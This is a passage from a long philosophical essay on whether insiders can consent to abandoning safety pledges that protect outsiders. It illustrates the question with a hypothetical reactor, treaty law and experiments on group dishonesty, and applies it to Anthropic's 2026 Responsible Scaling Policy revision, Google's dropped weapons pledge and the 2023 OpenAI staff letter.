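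But the woman is deciding about her own life, over which the suitors had no claim, while the residents do have a claim over what happens to their own lungs. If anyone in the reactor case resembles the woman, it is a resident whose safety 210 other people have voted on. Nozick's example shows that being affected by a decision isn't enough to give you a say in it, but not that other people may decide how much danger you live in. The example is convincing because we respect a person's control over her own life, and that respect counts against the insiders.

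Carens agrees that the choice belongs to the woman but points out that it was limited. When Nozick was writing, the law didn't allow her to marry another woman, and staying single carried heavy penalties. Her right to make the final decision didn't restore the options that other people had already removed. The town would be in a similar position if the company let it vote for higher pressure or closing the plant, but not for keeping the existing limit.

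### A veto for everyone in danger

If the company needs the consent of every resident it puts in danger, the problem of the lone holdout returns. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that a rule like this would make social life impossible. Even at the lower pressure, the reactor carries some risk for every resident, so any one of them could shut it down by refusing consent. Under the same rule, a single pedestrian could keep ambulances off the road, since ambulances occasionally hit pedestrians.

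Hansson answers that exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable without her individual consent if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, you and I endanger each other by driving to work, but we both benefit from being able to drive. In the reactor vote, the residents take on the danger while the insiders keep the money. Even sharing the money might not be enough, because the company's whole gain comes to $400 per resident, and the extra danger to each resident is valued at $594, using $10 million per death. Some residents might still prefer the $400, since people value their safety differently, but the company can't find out how these residents value theirs without asking them.

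The town could decide by majority vote or through its council, as towns do about other hazards, so asking the residents doesn't require giving each of them a veto. A resident on the losing side would still face a risk she had rejected, but she would have had a vote, and the people who outvoted her would face the same risk. Fung and Gray also describe weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a rule requiring decision-makers to review the effects on others. They suggest using the all-affected principle modestly, as a kind of alarm. If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, something may be wrong and somebody should investigate. By that standard, the reactor vote should be investigated, because the company didn't even hold a hearing.

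Living below the plant doesn't show that residents consent to the higher pressure, though the company might claim it does. A family that bought a house there while the pressure limit was in force accepted, at most, the risk at that limit. Staying after the pressure goes up is weak evidence of consent if moving would mean selling at a heavy loss. Silence doesn't count as agreement either when the company hasn't told residents the new odds of an accident.

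### Speaking for people nobody can ask

The company can ask the adults in the town for consent, but not babies or people who will be born there in forty years. An organisation whose mistakes could harm people on every continent can't ask most living people either, so someone has to represent everyone it can't ask.

A regulator has experts and can force the company to obey, but it answers to local voters, as attorneys general do, and its rules may not cover new hazards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that businesspeople shouldn't exploit market failures just because the law can't prohibit every one of them. Where the law has gaps, they should behave as ideal regulation would require. This standard is demanding and probably a good one, but insiders who decide for themselves what ideal regulation would require may settle on lenient rules.

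Independent trustees, such as the members of OpenAI's safety committee, can act earlier than a regulator because they can see what happens inside the organisation. Their value depends on who appoints them and what information they receive. If the reactor's investors choose the trustees and can dismiss them, the trustees are effectively insiders too.

A citizens' assembly would avoid that problem. The town could draw 100 residents by lot and let them question the engineers for several weekends and then vote. They would live with the result, and the company would not have picked them. They would also learn far more than most referendum voters have time to. But their vote would only be advice unless the company had agreed in advance to accept it. And they would represent the people of 2090 only if they chose to think about them.

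Hypothetical consent can cover everyone, including the unborn, because nobody has to be present. The insiders could ask what they would accept if they didn't know whether they would be an investor or a child in the town. This test is useful for ruling plans out. If no sensible person would accept the higher pressure without compensation, the company shouldn't go ahead. It is a much weaker reason to go ahead, because insiders who favor a plan can simply imagine residents who agree to it.

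All of these proxies might also come to put their own interests ahead of those of the people they speak for. Goodin gives a British example in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*. Before the Great Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote, the *Poor Man's Guardian* predicted that the people who gained their freedom would help everyone else gain theirs. But the middle-class people who got the vote didn't help, and they wanted to preserve institutions they had previously attacked. Goodin thinks this is hardly surprising, because each new voter makes the existing votes count for less.

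If the company gave the town council a veto over the pressure and a share of the $20 million, the council too would have a new reason not to think about the village downwind. It would be safer to give the village its own seat, or a proxy whose pay doesn't depend on what the company decides.

*Global democracy* (Goodin 2010) draws a more hopeful lesson from the history of democracy. Long before everyone could vote, people had limited the arbitrary power of rulers and made them accountable to a few others, and these were early steps towards votes for all. By that standard, a company that needs the council's agreement has made progress even if the village still has no say, but villagers could die in a leak before they get one.

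## The case that changed circumstances, not consent, justify the change

One night a cooling valve sticks at the chemical plant. The engineer on duty works out that the vessel will crack unless she forces more coolant through it, which requires running the reactor above the promised pressure for six hours. She has no time to wake the town council, let alone 50,000 residents. She raises the pressure, and she is right to, although nobody has consented. A vote by the 210 insiders that evening wouldn't have changed what she ought to do.

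On this view, a company may drop a commitment to protect people when keeping it no longer protects them, regardless of who consents. The view is attractive to a company that wants to abandon a safety mission, because the company can appeal to the outsiders' interests as well as its own. But circumstances always change after a company makes a pledge, so the view needs a test to distinguish changes that make the commitment ineffective from those that only make it more expensive to keep.

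### Justified but not released

The British philosopher W. D. Ross explained in *The Right and the Good* (1930) how it can be right to break a binding promise. He thought we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping people and making up for wrongs we have done, which he called *prima facie* duties. Each one settles what you should do unless a weightier duty opposes it. If you have promised to meet a friend and come across a road accident on the way, you should stop and help. But the promise still counts, and Ross thought you should make it up to your friend afterwards. If your friend had called to cancel, you would owe him nothing.

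The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar distinction about rights. You infringe a person's right if you do something that right forbids, but you violate it only if you also act wrongly. In an example from Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. He infringes the owner's rights without violating them, and most people think he should pay for the furniture.

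A company can be justified in breaking a promise even if no one has released it from that promise. Only the person who received the promise can release the company, so insiders can't. Nor can insiders justify breaking the promise by voting to do so, because the justification depends on facts that a vote can't create.

Ross also thought the facts had to be weighty enough to justify breaking a promise. If keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good and breaking it would do 1,001 units for somebody else, he thought you should keep it. The original reactor vote is hard to justify by this standard. Even if preventing a death is worth only $5 million, the company's profit exceeds the harm by about $5 million a year, which is a small gain for breaking a promise, especially when the people breaking it keep the money.

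### What the company still owes

The engineer owes the town an explanation in the morning, but a board with three months to think also owes the town a warning. Thomson thought that someone who expects to infringe a claim should first ask to be released from it if there is time. A warning lets residents campaign for a legal cap, hire their own expert or move their children's school.

The company should also give its reasons in a form the residents can check, because "the limit no longer protects you" is a claim about their safety, and they may know things the board doesn't. Those reasons should include why a smaller departure from the pledge wouldn't have been enough.

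Repair depends on the harm the breach caused. The hiker pays for the furniture, and the company might pay for alarms and shelters. More importantly, the company should lower the pressure again once the valve is fixed. An emergency that justifies six hours of high pressure doesn't justify a seventh, let alone deleting the limit from the operating manual.

### How treaty law handles changed circumstances

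Governments face this problem with treaties, which can last for decades while the world changes. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do. A state can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation it owed to the other parties.

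The International Court of Justice has read these conditions narrowly. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and later announced it was ending the treaty, citing the political upheaval in eastern Europe, the project's shrinking economic value, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. In 1997 the court ruled that even together these changes didn't transform Hungary's obligations enough to justify ending the treaty. In an earlier case about Icelandic fishing, the court had held that a heavier burden isn't enough unless it makes performance "something essentially different" from what the party took on.

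The Convention also doesn't let states use changed circumstances to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary. States want borders to hold when circumstances change, because that is when somebody will want to move them. The same reasoning applies to a safety limit that has become burdensome, because that is when the people bound by it will want to loosen it.

A state that wants to withdraw must also notify the other parties, give its reasons and ordinarily wait at least three months for objections. The 210 insiders did none of this, and nothing about the reactor or the town had changed.

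States negotiate treaties with lawyers on both sides, whereas a safety pledge is often a one-sided announcement. A company might raise this difference as an objection, but it doesn't justify a looser test. The other state in a treaty at least had a chance to negotiate its own exit terms and can retaliate if it thinks the excuse is false, while the town had no such chance and can't retaliate.

### What Anthropic changed

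Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause is a good case for this test because the company defended the change by citing its circumstances. The table compares the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, with the February 24 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Plans the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, plus industry-wide recommendations it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally |
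| If required security isn't ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented" it | Delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or if all close competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them |
| If a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Anthropic may go ahead, but must compare its safety with its rivals' and describe its efforts to promote regulation |
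| Public notice of changes | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

Like any change to the policy, the rewrite needed the board's approval and nobody else's.

The company's main reason was what it called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor quoted, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

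In its announcement, Anthropic gave further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. With such ambiguous results, Anthropic had a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act, and the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. The company also feared that no developer could meet the strictest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

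Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. It deserves some credit for changing the text openly instead. It had already met the third of its safety levels in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost. The promise it gave up concerned more dangerous models that it had not yet built.

### Whether the circumstances had changed

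Anthropic's early public statements gave little sign that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its commitment. In February 2026, the company wrote that it had always expected the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped governments would be helping by then. But Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to British proposals, described the policy as protocols "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. A reader would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would pause even if others didn't. The first version of the policy did warn that the framework would "evolve over time", but a warning that details may change doesn't tell readers that the main promise depends on competitors.

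Anthropic had also foreseen the problem. A footnote in its May 2025 policy allowed an exception if rivals were careless, which covered almost exactly the situation the company later cited. The RAND report wasn't news either, since it came out in 2024 and the May 2025 policy listed it as guidance on security. That policy also described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", but nine months later Anthropic feared that the higher ones might be impossible without collective action.

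The hardest claim to defend is that the change had already transformed what Anthropic had to do. Anthropic described a scenario in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it. It wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Under Article 62, a state can't withdraw from a treaty because of a change it merely expects.

Anthropic can reasonably answer that if it had waited until a rival was racing ahead, it would have been rewriting its promise in the middle of a crisis, with no time to warn anyone, and that changing course early is more honest. But it could have given early warning without giving up the commitment. The old footnote already said what Anthropic might do if a rival passed the threshold, and what it would then owe the public. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause, with that exception, and used the exception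 if a rival did pass the threshold.

The footnote didn't cover the possibility that Anthropic would reach a threshold first and find the required safeguards impossible. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop in that case, which was the purpose of the promise.

According to Semafor, a board member described the new approach as avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will beg to be freed when he hears the Sirens. A commitment to pause is supposed to work the same way, and pressure from competitors is the most predictable reason an AI company would want to escape it. The case would be different if keeping the commitment had already become dangerous, but by its own account Anthropic was only preparing for that possibility.

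The February change therefore fails the treaty test, but that doesn't prove pausing would have been wise. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone would make a catastrophe more likely, Ross's theory would allow it to break its promise when the time came to pause. The company would still owe outsiders a warning, an explanation and amends.

Anthropic explained its reasons at length but gave little warning, announcing the new version on the day it took effect. It partly made up for the change with published Risk Reports every three to six months, outside review of some of them, and a roadmap of safety goals. But the roadmap goals are explicitly "not hard commitments", so they can't replace a hard commitment.

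### The critics and Anthropic's answers

Some critics think Anthropic simply broke its word. thezvi reported that some outsiders had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. If they are right, the harm goes beyond Anthropic, because careful companies will now find it harder to persuade anyone that their promises are sincere.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, by contrast, argued that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as chatbots' ordinary errors, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right, outsiders lost less in February than the other critics believe, but they also had less protection before then than Anthropic's reputation suggested.

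The best-known attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, it accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control. It also said Anthropic used "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the dropped commitments to pause. They also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

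More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The coalition is impressively broad, but that makes the statement poor evidence about the pause in particular. An accelerationist who signed presumably objects to Anthropic's power or its regulatory proposals and doesn't want anyone to pause.

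The word "quietly" is also unfair to the February change, because Anthropic published the new text with a long explanation of why it no longer made the old commitment. That explanation is essentially its answer to the charge of weakening its pledges. The accusation about branding is harder to answer that way, because if the promise to pause helped Anthropic recruit researchers and raise money, Anthropic kept those benefits after dropping the promise.

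Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had already made a similar complaint. Fortune (2026) reported in September that he was resigning because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. In a television interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that interpretation almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026).

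### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made a similar argument a year before Anthropic did. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The company then published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies mainly intended to injure people. It said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

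In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons.

Competition between countries had grown since 2018. But the old pledge protected people whom an AI weapon might injure, and better AI in China does not make such a weapon any less dangerous to them. Google is in effect arguing that other people, the citizens of democracies, now need protection more. In Ross's terms, this is a conflict between a promise and a duty to help, and the duty could in principle justify breaking the promise.

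However, it is hard to see from this argument why Google's help matters. If other firms would build equally good weapons anyway, democracies don't need Google to drop its pledge. If they wouldn't, the pledge was still preventing some weapons from being built, and Google has to show that the extra weapons will save more people than they harm. That may be true of some systems, such as missile defences, but if those were the reason, Google could have made an exception for defensive systems instead of removing the whole list.

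The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. When several companies change course together, each can cite the others as part of its changed circumstances.

### Whether a company in the race can cite the race

The rival's plant across the river already runs at high pressure. Suppose a leak there is as likely and as deadly as one at the company's reactor would be without its pressure limit. If the company lifts its limit because its rival never had one, expected deaths from the two plants rise from about 3 a year to about 6. Competing with a rival that has no limit makes the company's limit expensive to keep, but the limit still prevents as many deaths as before.

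Anthropic's argument is better than this, because it claims that keeping the limit would backfire. Suppose the rival may drive the chemical company out of business if the company keeps its limit, then buy its plant and run it so hard that the yearly chance of a deadly leak is 1 in 500. The company's reactor would then cause 6 expected deaths a year, compared with 3 if the company raises the pressure itself. On these figures, lifting the limit saves lives only if the chance of a takeover is above about 50%. Anthropic called its own scenario "likely enough" to prepare for, but did not estimate its probability.

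Anthropic's own history also complicates its forecast. The company credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If rivals did follow its lead then, they may also follow it in loosening their commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the result as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further.

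Treaty law bars a state from relying on a change that its own breach produced. Read strictly, this rule doesn't count against Anthropic, because building powerful models didn't breach its policy. But a wider rule in international law bars a state from pleading necessity if it contributed to the emergency, and in the Danube case the court held this against Hungary as well. Anthropic has contributed to the AI race by building some of the most capable models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's investor prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

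A company in the race can sometimes cite the race to justify a change. Even if it helped create a danger, it may still be the one best placed to reduce it, just as a driver who helped cause a pile-up should still move his car if it is blocking the ambulance. But the company takes on an extra obligation. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes as So8res, isn't sure whether it is right to build dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. He is confident, though, that anyone who does so must do everything possible to "*change the circumstances*". The old footnote included a modest version of this duty, a promise to press the US government for regulation. The 2026 policy calls for Anthropic to describe its advocacy, which is weaker than a promise to invest in it.

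On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is some evidence that a company can slow part of its work on its own, even in a race and less than two weeks after selling shares to the public. It also supports the company's defenders, since Anthropic had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But the old commitment covered training as well as release, and it let outsiders know in advance when the company would stop, whereas a company that is merely free to pause can decide each time not to.

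### Who decides that circumstances have changed

The town can send an inspector to look at the stuck valve, but it's much harder for anyone outside Anthropic to check a forecast of what its competitors would do if it paused. The people who made that forecast also worked for a company that stood to gain from it. They may have sincerely believed it, as people often do when a conclusion benefits them.

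Anthropic seems to accept part of this point. In its 2026 policy, it says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. If the company relies heavily on comparisons with its rivals to justify going ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. An April amendment also let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These measures are better than leaving the judgment to management, but the reviewers can only publish criticism. If they conclude that Anthropic's circumstances haven't changed enough, they can't make it keep its word.

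A company that wants to be able to use this defence could prepare for it when it makes the pledge. It could name the events that would suspend the commitment, let an outside panel decide whether they have happened, promise three months' notice except in an emergency, and say when the commitment will resume. The chemical company could write these terms on a single page and let the town's inspector make the final decision on whether there was an emergency. The engineer could still raise the pressure that night, but the board couldn't use her six hours as a reason to keep it high.

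## Whether insiders' agreement is good evidence that outsiders will be safe

Insiders can't waive an outsider's claims, but they might still be reliable witnesses to her safety. The company's engineers know the reactor better than anyone outside does, so an inspector deciding whether the pressure limit still protected the town would want to hear from them. If all 200 employees agreed to lift the limit, a resident who had heard only about the vote might take it as good news, because it could mean the limit had never done much.

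Agreement among many people can be very strong evidence. If each of the 210 insiders had a 60% chance of judging the danger correctly, and they all judged independently, the majority would be right about 99.8% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in the eighteenth century to study juries and assemblies. But unlike jurors, who gain nothing from a wrong verdict, the insiders each gain $95,000 a year if they lift the limit, which could bias them all toward judging the danger to be low.

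The resident needs to know how often insiders would approve a dangerous change. Suppose she starts out thinking a change is as likely to be dangerous as harmless, and that insiders approve 95% of harmless changes. If they approve only 10% of dangerous ones, their approval should raise her confidence that this one is harmless from 50% to about 90%. If they approve 80% of dangerous ones because they profit from them, their approval should raise her confidence only to 54%.

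### How much each voter owns

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales modelled shareholders who vote on whether their company should pay to stop polluting. Each shareholder in the model cares at least a little about other people and votes as if her vote will decide the result, since it matters only if it does.

Suppose a shareholder owns a share *s* of the company. A safeguard costs the company *C* a year and spares outsiders an expected harm of *H*, and she values a dollar in someone else's pocket at *w* dollars in her own. Keeping the safeguard costs her *sC*. It benefits outsiders by *H* and costs the other owners (1 − *s*)*C*. She votes to keep it if

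*w*[*H* − (1 − *s*)*C*] > *sC*,

which is the same as

*H* > *C*(1 − *s* + *s*/*w*).

If her share is tiny compared with *w*, the right-hand side is almost exactly *C*, so she keeps the safeguard whenever it prevents more harm than it costs. She doesn't have to be unusually generous, because keeping it costs her so little. As her share grows, the harm has to be much larger before she will give up the money.

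For the reactor, *C* is $20 million and *H* is $29.7 million, if preventing a death is worth $10 million. The table shows how three owners would vote if each would give up one cent to save somebody else a dollar (*w* = 0.01).

| Owner's share | Yearly cost to the owner of keeping the limit | Everyone else's net gain, counted at 1% | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2,000 | $97,000 | Keep |
| 1/210 (an equal split) | $95,200 | $98,000 | Keep, narrowly |
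| 10% | $2 million | $117,000 | Lift |

An owner votes to lift the limit if his share is above about half a percent and to keep it if his share is below that. All three owners have the same values and information, so a resident who learned that the 10% owner wanted to lift the limit would learn mostly about the size of his share and little about whether lifting it was safe.

The insiders in the original case split the profit evenly and all voted to lift. By this model, each of them either valued a resident's dollar at less than a cent or thought that preventing a death was worth less than about $10 million. An owner who put that value at $5 million would vote to lift even if she cared about the residents as much as herself, although the town could still expect about three more deaths a year. A vote by perfectly unselfish owners therefore shows that they think the change does more good than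 harm overall, not that they think outsiders will be safe.

Broccardo and colleagues apply their model to a 1984 decision by the chemical company DuPont, which released a toxic substance, PFOA, into the Ohio River instead of spending about $19 million to incinerate it. The pollution did about $350 million of harm. Incineration would have cost the Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of the company, $3.8 million. By the model, the family would have opposed it if they put a weight of less than about 1% on other people's welfare. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

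The model assumes that every voter knows how large the harm is, which is unlikely in a real company. Founders and senior engineers know the most about the danger and often own the largest stakes, while an investor with 0.01% may never have read a safety report. So the insiders with the least financial reason to downplay the harm also tend to know the least about it. A salaried engineer with no shares might provide better evidence than either group, as long as her job doesn't depend on the answer.

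### Selling instead of voting

Insiders can also agree to drop a safeguard without voting on it. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes how a takeover can cause this. Suppose the chemical company is worth $500 million with the limit and $700 million without it. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a price that values the company at $600 million. If he gets a majority, he says, he will make the remaining shareholders sell at a lower price, one that values the company at $550 million.

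A small shareholder who would vote to keep the limit will probably sell anyway. Her few shares almost certainly won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so she barely feels responsible for what happens to the town. If the bid succeeds, she is better off having sold, and if it fails, she can buy her shares back at the old price. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds and the new owner lifts a limit that most of the old owners would have voted to keep.

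Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". Drift in the other direction is rare, because a bidder who wanted to restore the limit would have to pay $700 million for a company that would then be worth $500 million. They think the problem is less serious than it used to be, since American law now makes it hard to punish shareholders who hold out, and companies have defences that effectively force a bidder to win a vote. But they suspect some drift remains, because many directors wrongly believe they must maximize the share price. As ProMarket points out, the argument also depends on shareholders who judge their actions only by the consequences. A follower of Kant, who asks whether everyone could act as she does, might refuse to sell.

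Hart and Zingales found a case where competition helps, though people often assume it makes all this worse. Suppose the plant makes 10 million units a year and the limit adds $2 to the cost of each, which gives the $20 million. If the market price falls until the plant could earn only $1 a unit even without the limit, keeping the limit means closing down and giving up $10 million. That is half the original sacrifice, so the owners are more likely to make it.

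The employees, however, would lose their jobs and would probably see the matter differently. Hart and Zingales accept that such attachments could make survival the first concern and lead to a vote for the dirty technology. This weakens insiders' agreement as evidence of safety, because stopping is sometimes the safest thing an organisation can do, and insiders have the most to lose from concluding that it should stop.

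### What happens when people decide together

In these models, making the decision doesn't change people's values. But experiments on lying suggest that deciding together can change how people behave.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, put participants in Germany into pairs. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, then rolled a die in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros; otherwise neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time. Over 20 rounds, the 20 pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, and half of the B players reported a match in every round. People who played both roles alone also cheated, but less, reporting matches in 55% of rounds. When player B received one euro regardless of the reports, the rate fell to about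 42%, so sharing the profits seems to have mattered.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that Wouda and colleagues repeated the main version and found a similar but smaller effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* describes seven large, preregistered studies that found no credible evidence that feeling committed to another person makes people more dishonest. That counts against loyalty as the explanation, but leaves open whether people cheat more together because they share the money or because they talk.

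*I Lie?* (Kocher, Schudy and Spantig, 2016) reports an experiment at the University of Munich in which discussion greatly increased lying. The researchers showed 273 participants videos of die rolls and paid them according to the number they reported. The researchers could see every lie, and the participants knew that the computer had chosen the video. Of the people who reported alone, 61.5% lied. Others first chatted online in groups of three for up to five minutes. In groups that earned money only if all three members gave the same number, 89.7% lied. When each member's pay depended only on her own report, 86.3% lied, and the difference between the two kinds of group was not statistically significant.

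In twelve of the groups with shared pay, every member had reported honestly when alone earlier in the session, though some had seen the best-paid number and so had no reason to lie. After the chat, 92% of the people in these twelve groups lied. Participants argued for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and for honesty in only 19.

The chat also changed what participants thought was normal. Kocher and colleagues asked them, before and after, to guess what share of people in an earlier experiment had claimed the highest payment. Those who chatted in groups raised their guesses by 31 to 36 percentage points, compared with 13 points for those who worked alone. This weakens any appeal to Condorcet's mathematics, which assumes that people judge independently. If the company's insiders talk one another into believing in a long meeting that every plant runs a little hot, their 210 votes provide much less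 evidence than 210 independent opinions would.

### When somebody else pays for it

The lies in these two experiments cost only the researchers money. Overall, people lie less when a stranger would suffer. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. On a scale from 0 (honest reporting) to 100 (the most profitable lie), groups scored 17.5 points lower when their lies took money from other participants or from a charity.

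This is the most encouraging result for the town in this research, but it may not apply to boards. The reduction was clear only where group members submitted separate reports at the same time. Where the group talked and gave one joint answer, harm to third parties made no significant difference. There were only 30 treatments of that kind, so researchers could easily have missed a real effect. Still, these experiments don't support the expectation that a board will be gentler with outsiders because it deliberates.

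The laboratory figures probably exaggerate how dishonest groups are outside the laboratory. Average scores were about 47 in laboratories and 13 in field experiments, perhaps because people who sign up for paid experiments care more about the money. But groups in real companies sometimes cheat at strangers' expense. Volkswagen's engineers worked together to manipulate emissions tests, and Leib and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra pollution in the United States caused 59 early deaths.

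Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran a starker test in Bonn with 787 participants. Some chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a laboratory mouse. Others acted as buyers and sellers who could share up to €20 if they agreed on a price and let the mouse die. The traders were more willing to let the mouse die than the people who chose alone. In the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk says that people in large markets can tell themselves that their influence is negligible, or that if they don't trade, "someone else will". AI companies make a more sophisticated version of this argument when they cite their rivals.

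The mouse resembles the town's residents more closely than a research budget does, since it bears the harm and has no part in the deal. But the comparison between markets and individuals is disputable, because traders could have several chances to give in while people who decided alone chose only once. Repetition may therefore explain some of the difference. Some economists have argued that the results support the opposite conclusion about markets.

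There is also evidence that people will give up money for outsiders. Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets studied pension savers who voted for more sustainable investment. Broccardo and colleagues cite their work among field experiments in which people preferred socially responsible investments even when these had lower expected returns. This fits the voting model well, because a pension saver owns a tiny share of each company in the fund and doesn't work with the managers whose plans she might obstruct. Her vote is a reason to trust small, scattered owners with a safeguard, but it gives a resident little evidence of how founders and employees would vote on a safeguard that blocked a large payment to them.

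### The OpenAI staff letter

OpenAI's employees came close to unanimity in November 2023. The board had dismissed Altman on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam* (2023). They demanded that the three directors holding out resign and reverse the decision. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said it couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee. If they all did, 97% of the staff had signed.

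The letter appealed to the mission as well as to the company's interests. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the employees as writing that OpenAI's executives had told the board that resigning "would best serve our mission, company, stakeholders, employees and the public". The employees also complained that the board had said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, which they took as evidence that the directors were unfit to run the company. But an organisation whose Charter puts its duty to humanity first has to be able to consider whether humanity would be better off without it.

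A charitable reading is that the staff knew Altman, had heard little from the board to justify firing him, and thought the chaos was itself dangerous. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that unless Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, came back, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". If everyone left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would be supervising a company with no staff while the same people built the same technology there.

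A less charitable reading is that the employees had financial motives. OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell some of their shares, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Investors, who also stood to lose money, were pressing for Altman's return too, the South China Morning Post reported in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

Social pressure may also explain some of the signatures. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 people, including several executives, signed at the outset, and that more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon. The later signatories knew that most of their colleagues and some of their bosses had already signed. Like the small shareholder facing a takeover bid, each could also think that their own signature wouldn't change the outcome, but that withholding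 it might be awkward at work.

One person could have had all of these motives, and a list of names can't show which mattered most. The threat to join Microsoft counts somewhat against the view that the staff were mainly protecting the mission, since they were offering to continue their work at a company with no comparable duty to humanity. But they may have been bluffing, or thought a threat was the quickest way to save the nonprofit from its own board.

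Ilya Sutskever's signature looks like the most informative one. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, so he knew the board's reasons and had changed his mind. But the post that PYMNTS quoted expressed regret about what had happened to the company, saying he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" and would do everything he could to reunite it. He didn't say whether the board had been wrong about the danger to anyone else.

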